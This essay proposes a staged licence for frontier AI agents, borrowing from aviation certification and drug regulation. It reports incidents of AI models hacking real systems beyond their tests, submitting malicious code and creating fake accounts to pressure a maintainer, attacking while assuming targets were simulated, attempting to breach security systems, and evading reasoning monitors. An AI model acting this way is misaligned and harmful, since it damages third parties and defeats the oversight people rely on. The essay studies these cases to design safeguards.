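OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August.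 The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It deserves credit for looking, but a regulator that relied on prompt reports from the developer would also have been unaware of the fourth incident for about seven months.

Government testers had a similar failure. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise and ran it without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

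The model may have acted more recklessly because it suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The paper recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is sound advice, since the belief may be wrong.

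AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access and adding monitoring during tests.

Smith proposed licensing three stages, so that the rules would apply before release. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Regulating before release has precedents in medicine and aviation. The FDA can already block a drug's first human trial, and a prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can fly.

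### Weights that nobody can recall

Some AI systems are easier for regulators to take out of use than aeroplanes are. When the FAA grounds a type of aircraft, every owner has to stop flying it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and modify the model, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to be able to make hosting sites take harmful models down. That would slow the spread but would not remove copies on private computers.

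Treatment with Elevidys, the gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, is irreversible, but stopping shipments protects patients who have not yet received it. Publishing a model's weights exposes everyone at the first release, and withdrawing them later cannot undo a mistake. Permission to publish therefore needs stronger evidence than permission to run the same model on a server. Refusing permission also has a downside, because outside researchers and small firms benefit from models they can inspect and adapt.

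### Eight years and ten weeks

Joby first applied to certify its air taxi in November 2018, and eight years later it still has no type certificate. By contrast, the AI model that contradicted Cotra's forecast came out two and a half months after its predecessor. Even the FDA's 180-day target for premarket approval would be long for AI. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would roughly triple during one review.

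The speed of AI development also makes a service record weaker evidence. Engine hours were good evidence for ETOPS, the scheme for twin-engined airliners, because the engines stayed much the same while the hours accumulated. But an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

AI systems gather experience far faster than aircraft do. If a million people use a model once a day, it reaches 30 million uses in a month. By the 3/n rule, a month with no failures reported would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. This only works for failures that someone would notice and report. It is useful for tracking dangerous medical advice that patients complain about, but it would reveal little about users who quietly got help with a weapon.

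Anderljung and colleagues suggested that future safety standards might require developers to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to similarly slow changes. Smaller steps would make each model's record more relevant to its successor. But a developer that took them would lose part of its lead over rivals, so few would do so voluntarily.

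### Harms that leave no second chance

Regulators have learned a lot from disasters. The 1938 drug law followed the deaths of about 100 Americans from a poisonous medicine, and the 787's battery fires and the 737 MAX crashes also led to better rules. In every case the harm stopped, and people were left to study it.

Carpenter and Ezell warned that the worst harms from AI might create conditions that are hard to escape. A pandemic started with a model's help, or a system nobody could shut down, might leave no chance to correct the rule that allowed it. They also warned against assuming that future harms can't be worse than past ones. But they did not think a frightening scenario alone justifies the strictest rule, since people would respond to the danger and limit some of the damage.

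Aviation's best answer is to count smaller failures, as the FAA did with single engine shutdowns. Unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise were also common enough to measure, occurring in 21% of runs (95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). A regulator could require that rate to fall before allowing more internet access. But nobody knows how AI's minor failures relate to catastrophic ones. A single engine shutdown is half of a double engine failure, whereas a fake account on a software site may have little to do with a pandemic.

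### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have spent years trying to certify machine learning for much simpler jobs than those of frontier AI. The established standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to document the whole life of a program and trace its code back to its requirements, so that a reviewer can check which requirement a given piece of code serves. Reviewers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour this way, because it comes from training on data.

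EASA has begun to base its assurance of neural networks on their data and conditions of use. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss firm Daedalean studied a network that finds runways in camera images. The developer of such a network can list the runways, weather and lighting it must handle, show that the training images cover them, and measure the error rate on images not used in training. In November 2025, EASA published proposed guidance based on this approach for systems that assist people or work alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later.

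The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that finish learning before installation from those that continue to learn in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the roadmap treats AI as a tool and calls for a clear division between human and automated responsibilities. The paper doubts that the FAA's approach is enough for catastrophic failures. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write an industry standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. Its drafts concentrate on models that stop learning before they enter service.

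These methods could cover some parts of a frontier AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, because a developer can say what the filter must catch and measure how often it fails. They do not fit the general-purpose model itself, because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it or show that the training data covers them. If regulators with decades of experience still limit themselves to narrow, fixed systems under human supervision, a licence for a frontier model cannot offer the same assurance as an aircraft's type certificate.

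### Licensing and its rivals

Licensing briefly looked likely. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, along with letting a supervisor penalise firms. They put the standards and the regulator's ability to see what developers are doing ahead of enforcement, which makes sense because a licensing office without either would have little basis for refusing a licence.

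Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, called it a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Caution has real drawbacks for AI, as it does for light aeroplanes, because a model that helps find new drugs could save lives. Their objection is much stronger against licensing every application than against licensing only a handful of the most capable models.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argued that each can be technically or institutionally infeasible, or poorly matched to the harm it is meant to prevent. Goals such as safety, privacy and fairness may also conflict, so a regulator told to secure all of them may have to sacrifice some. This is a good argument for limiting a licence to a short list of dangers. It is equally an argument against assuming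 that lighter rules are easy, since a disclosure law also needs a definition of the product and someone able to understand the disclosures.

The supporters mainly argue, as AI Now found, that a regulator has much more influence before a product reaches the market, when the firm needs its permission, than afterwards. The FDA, for example, took years to remove Makena, the drug that failed to prevent premature births. AI Now also wanted developers to prove that their products bring benefits, which safety rules for AI rarely require. For a general-purpose model, those benefits may be as hard to measure as the risk.

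Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the models' capabilities. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. For example, repairing software faster would limit the damage from any model used for hacking, including one a foreign developer published without a licence. Resilience is therefore most useful where approval offers the least protection. But it takes years to build, and some defences would have to be ready before the first model that makes them necessary.

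## Drafting a first licence for a frontier AI system

Suppose a developer wants to sell a general-purpose agent that can write code, run programs, change files, browse the web, fill in forms and send messages. The developer expects the public to start 100 million sessions a day, where a session is one task from the user's request to the agent's last action. The thresholds in this example are placeholders for numbers that a legislature or regulator would have to choose.

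### Salvador's scheme

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's type certification to AI. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration oversees any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations:

1. The developer reports how much computing it plans to use.
2. It describes the model, the safety measures and the security of its data centres, and predicts how capable the model will be at set points in training. If the agency accepts this, it authorises training.
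3. During training, agency staff compare the model with the predictions. Meanwhile the agency writes the certification basis, and the developer plans experiments to prove each requirement.
4. The developer runs the experiments and argues that the results meet the requirements. The agency repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which.
5. The agency issues a "deployment card", which states how the developer may release the model, and instructions for later tests, incident reports and inspections.

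The best feature of this scheme is that the agency writes its criteria while the model trains. Training takes months, so writing them need not add much delay, and the agency can adapt them to what the model proves able to do. If the model learns to navigate the web alone, for example, the agency might add a special condition that it obey robots.txt, a file where a website's owner lists pages that automated visitors should avoid.

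The predictions are less dependable, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Salvador would let the agency pause training if a model far exceeded the predictions, so the agency would have to accept wide prediction ranges or pause often.

The main alternative is to start at release, which would be simpler but would miss accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

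Salvador leaves the actual list of requirements to others, and rates writing a comprehensive one and proving each item among the hardest problems.

### What the licence covers

The regulator first decides whether the agent is new. If the developer's previous agent could change only its user's files, evidence about that agent is of little use in judging one that acts on other people's systems. The regulator should treat the later agent as new, regardless of how much computing went into it.

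Salvador would license the model alone, without the software around it. That is simpler, but it would not work for current products, because one licence would cover every product built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos for advanced work in cybersecurity and biology.

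The draft licence therefore covers a combination of:

- the weights, identified by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
- the tools, by class, such as reading the web, writing to other people's systems or spending money
- the safeguards and their settings, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests
- the users who may have access
- the changes the developer may make without applying again

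The last item works like the FDA's change control plans. The developer may tighten a safeguard immediately if it tells the regulator within a day and reruns a fixed set of tests. It needs approval to loosen a safeguard, add a class of tools or retrain the weights. Requiring approval for every change would leave known weaknesses unfixed while the developer waited. After the government's export order in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The classifier also blocked more harmless requests, so the fixed tests should measure how often a safeguard does this.

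Under the licence, the developer must disclose every safeguard. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) describes a hidden safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI. Anthropic made it visible after protests. An outside tester who doesn't know about a safeguard may also mistake deliberately weak answers for a lack of ability.

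### Five failures

The criteria have to define failure precisely enough for a tester to recognise it in a record of what the agent did.

| Failure | Means of compliance | What it cannot show | Limit that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised action:** the agent enters or changes another party's system without permission from someone entitled to give it | Realistic tasks with tempting shortcuts, then monitored real sessions | What it does in situations nobody tested | A person confirms payments, deletions and the use of any new password |
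| **Weapon help:** it makes a novice much more likely to complete a step towards a biological or chemical weapon | Trials in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the agent | Whether experts gain, or whether the stand-in predicts the real task | Only vetted laboratories get advanced biology functions |
| **Attack software:** it gives an unvetted user a working attack on a flaw that has no fix | Experts try to bypass the safeguards and record their hours | Bypasses that nobody has found | Only vetted security teams get advanced hacking functions |
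| **Evading control:** it disables or deceives the monitoring, or carries on after an order to stop | Planted opportunities to cheat, and shutdown drills | Whether it hides well enough to pass | Few permissions, and a monitor the agent cannot reach |
| **Loss of weights:** someone copies them out of the licensed data centres | Simulated break-ins by outside experts | Whether a better attacker would succeed | Few sites, few staff with access, and a cap on outgoing data |

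The definition of unauthorised action does not depend on what the agent believed. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated, and its mistake did not protect their owners. An action also isn't authorised just because the user wants it. If a user wants a supplier's price list and the agent gets it with a password it found online, that is a failure, because only the supplier could give permission.

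The regulator should define "much more likely" with a number. It might set the limit at twice the success rate of novices who have only existing tools. But if "existing tools" includes last year's AI models, the baseline will rise every year, and the permitted risk will rise with it, as it did along the FDA's chains of predicates. The baseline should therefore include only tools that were available on a stated date.

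The main alternative to defining failures is to require a score on a standard test. This takes less work, but such tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI then built another test from 20 newer flaws, because the model's training data might have included the old ones. The robots.txt condition is easy to check, but an agent could obey it and still break into a server.

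The limits should be part of the software, because limits set in the developer's terms of use instead would stop only honest users.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that the agent is safe enough for a particular use, which test results alone do not show. It begins with a claim about the system in a stated setting, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation.

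The following is part of an invented case for letting vetted users have the agent after a period of internal use.

*Main claim: among vetted users, the agent will take fewer than ten unauthorised actions a day.*

1. It will run no more than 1 million sessions a day. *Evidence:* a cap in the server software, which the regulator has tested.
2. Fewer than 1 session in 100,000 will contain an unauthorised action. *Evidence:* the monitor found none in 400,000 internal sessions.
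   - The monitor notices most failures. *Evidence:* it caught 800 of the 1,000 that testers planted.
   - Vetted users will set tasks like those the staff set. *Evidence:* a survey of what they plan to do.
   - The agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. *Evidence:* the staff used it for real work.

Because the monitor caught only 80% of the planted failures, the 400,000 sessions count as 320,000. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below 3/320,000, or about 1 in 107,000. At 1 million sessions a day, that means at most just over nine failures a day. A reviewer can also see from the argument which points to challenge: a survey is weak evidence of what users will do, and the agent may treat real work as a test.

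*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much fuller case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Paid experts try to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. A mathematical model combines these times with estimates of how long attackers would persist, and calculates how much harm the assistant adds. The developer repeats this after release and has to act before the risk forecast for a month ahead reaches the limit.

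This could serve as the means of compliance for help with weapons, although it covers only novices with less than $30,000. It also depends on the claim that the model behaves the same under evaluation as in use, which is hard to defend given the evidence that models recognise when they are being tested.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method behind it. They argue that engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe, whereas many AI safety cases rely on testers having found nothing wrong with a finished model. They also point out that nobody has settled who decides which hazards count. A badly made case can become "paper safety", used to approve a decision already taken.

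In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe.

The draft licence answers part of this criticism. The developer has to begin the safety case before training. The regulator chooses the five failures and pays a separate team to write the best case against approval. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea, the "risk case", because Britain's defence ministry rejected it and its inventors meant it to replace safety cases. That is a weak objection to using both, since a separate team has no reason to share the developer's assumptions.

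A fixed list of tests would be quicker to check than a safety case and easier to compare between firms. But it would fail in the same way as the plan for the Boeing 787's battery, because a reviewer cannot tell from a list that a test is missing.

### What 300,000 clean sessions prove

Suppose that the agent completes 300,000 sessions without an unauthorised action, and that the monitor would have caught any. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably below 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. At 100 million sessions a day, the number of failures could still be as high as:

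100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 a day

To reduce that to ten a day, the developer would need 30 million clean sessions. The public would run that many in just over seven hours, but staff running 10,000 sessions a day would take more than eight years.

Even the figure of 1,000 depends on future sessions resembling past ones. An attacker's sessions won't, because attackers search for the rare request that works. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans, would stop many of these attempts. But anyone who finds a method that works can share it, and thousands of failures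 may then follow within hours.

The figure also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If only 4% of the sessions show its ordinary behaviour, as in the earlier example, there could be as many as 25,000 failures a day.

The monitor is a further weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and can sometimes evade those monitors when testers instruct it to. Testing a monitor with planted failures mostly measures how often it catches the kinds of failure that testers thought of.

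### Three stages

The draft licence widens access only as fast as the evidence grows.

| Stage | Maximum sessions a day | Clean sessions needed to enter | Failures a day this could still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 10,000 | 3,000, in tests | 10 |
| Vetted users | 1 million | 300,000, in internal use | 10 |
| General release | 100 million | 30 million, among vetted users | 10 |

The measure is the number of unauthorised actions per session. Each stage allows 100 times as many sessions as the one before and requires 100 times as much evidence, so the possible number of failures stays at ten a day. Thirty days at a stage's maximum volume provide enough sessions to supply the evidence required for the next stage.

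Requiring a perfect record would reject some good products. An agent that fails once in 300,000 sessions fails a third as often as the limit for entering the vetted stage allows, but it has only about a 37% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure. The draft therefore lets a developer continue testing after one failure, and the agent passes if it completes 474,000 sessions in total, or 47.4 million at the next stage, without a second. This lowers the overall confidence from 95% to about 92%.

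In the first two stages, a second failure before the count is complete triggers the stop rule. The agent goes back a stage, or out of use if it is still in the first, until the developer has found the cause and begun a new count. After general release, 20 failures in a day trigger the rule. An agent that averaged ten failures a day would reach 20 by chance about once in 290 days. Serious harm, such as an interruption to a hospital's systems, stops the agent at any stage.

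Ten failures a day are tolerable if they are only a nuisance, such as unwanted web forms, but not if they are deleted company databases. The requirement for a person to confirm deletions therefore matters as much as the number of failures.

For weapon help and attack software, the regulator counts the hours that experts spend trying to bypass the safeguards. It might require 500 hours without a broadly effective bypass before release to vetted users and 5,000 before general release, and stop the agent if anyone finds such a bypass. For evading control, the agent must pass every planted test and shutdown drill before each stage, and one failure sends it back. For the security of the weights, the outside experts carry out simulated break-ins, the first before training, and must fail to copy the weights every time. If they succeed, use stops until the developer has closed the gap.

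A fixed wait, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan, would be easier to administer than a count of sessions. But a developer could complete the wait while hardly using the product. At 100 sessions a day, 90 days would produce only 9,000 sessions, which even without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Developers released several frontier models in stages in 2026 without a licence.

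| Model | First outside users | Wider release | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, from early April | About 150 more from 2 June, and a public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners, in late June | Everyone, on 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, on 3 September | Paying customers "in the coming days" | OpenAI |

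Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This count is good evidence that the model was useful, but it does not measure how often the model acted without permission or helped the wrong person. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, then released a public version less than three months later. Anthropic's reason, that it had stronger safeguards, is legitimate, but the company judged for itself whether they were strong enough.

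GPT-5.6 was the first model that the US government asked an American company to restrict before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials approved access "customer by customer", Sam Altman told his staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it would use the preview to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still work. It did not say what results would end or extend the preview.

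The preview lasted about two weeks. If each of the 20 partners had run 10,000 sessions a day, they would have completed 2.8 million. Even if none of those sessions had failed, the system could fail up to about 107 times a day at 100 million daily sessions. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. That objection is good against officials choosing customers one at a time, but weaker against a published threshold that any developer can meet.

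OpenAI added checks before releasing Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and held back the largest run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. A regulator would want to know the number of runs, because a model that made no attempts in 100 runs could still have a true rate of 3%.

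None of these releases had a stop rule agreed in advance, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed why one is needed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the export order arrived at 5.21 p.m. without details of the security concern. The company later tested other models on the one flaw for which the bypass had produced a working attack, and found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but another laboratory could easily check it.

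Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a scale for bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A licence could require the agent to be stopped if a bypass scores above a certain level. Stopping the agent for any bypass would be a simpler rule, but it would take every current model off the market.

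### After general release

The developer reports each failure within 24 hours. It keeps session records for 30 days, as Anthropic already does by default for its Mythos models, and should keep suspicious sessions longer, because somebody building a weapon may take months. The regulator can inspect the records without asking permission, so it doesn't depend on the developer's account.

The licence lasts a year. Salvador thinks certificates need not expire if the developer keeps testing. That would spare customers some uncertainty, but drug firms given accelerated approval have been slow to finish their tests once they could sell the product. If the developer's evidence is late, access to the agent should again be limited to vetted users, so that the regulator does not have to choose between switching it off for everybody and ignoring the deadline.

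The definitions of failure and the method of counting failures could become general rules once agents from several developers have qualified under them. The numerical thresholds should stay in guidance longer, because the first ones will probably be wrong. Writing everything into law after one licence would be quicker but would risk generalising too early, as the FDA did with Sarepta's virus.

### Hazards that no stage can measure

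Some hazards are too rare, too well hidden or too sudden to show up in the counts:

- *A weapon that kills thousands.* One case is too many, and a user who gets help won't report it. The regulator can keep the advanced biology functions out of general release indefinitely, however good the record, and require laboratories that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for.
- *An agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm.* A clean record is what such an agent would produce. The regulator can pay for research on models' internal workings and, until that is reliable, refuse the agent any permission that would let it do irreversible damage alone.
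- *Theft of the weights.* Years without a theft say little about a determined government's chances. The regulator can require security designed to withstand one, and refuse to authorise training without it.
- *Many copies failing at once.* The 3/n rule treats sessions as independent, but every session runs the same model, so one bad update or one shared bypass could affect millions. The regulator can require updates to reach 1% of users first, and cap how fast the agent can act on any one outside system.

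These precautions restrict useful work, and nobody can calculate how much risk they remove. If misuse of a capability could kill thousands, and the developer cannot keep that capability from the public by any of these means, the regulator should refuse general release even if the agent has passed every count.
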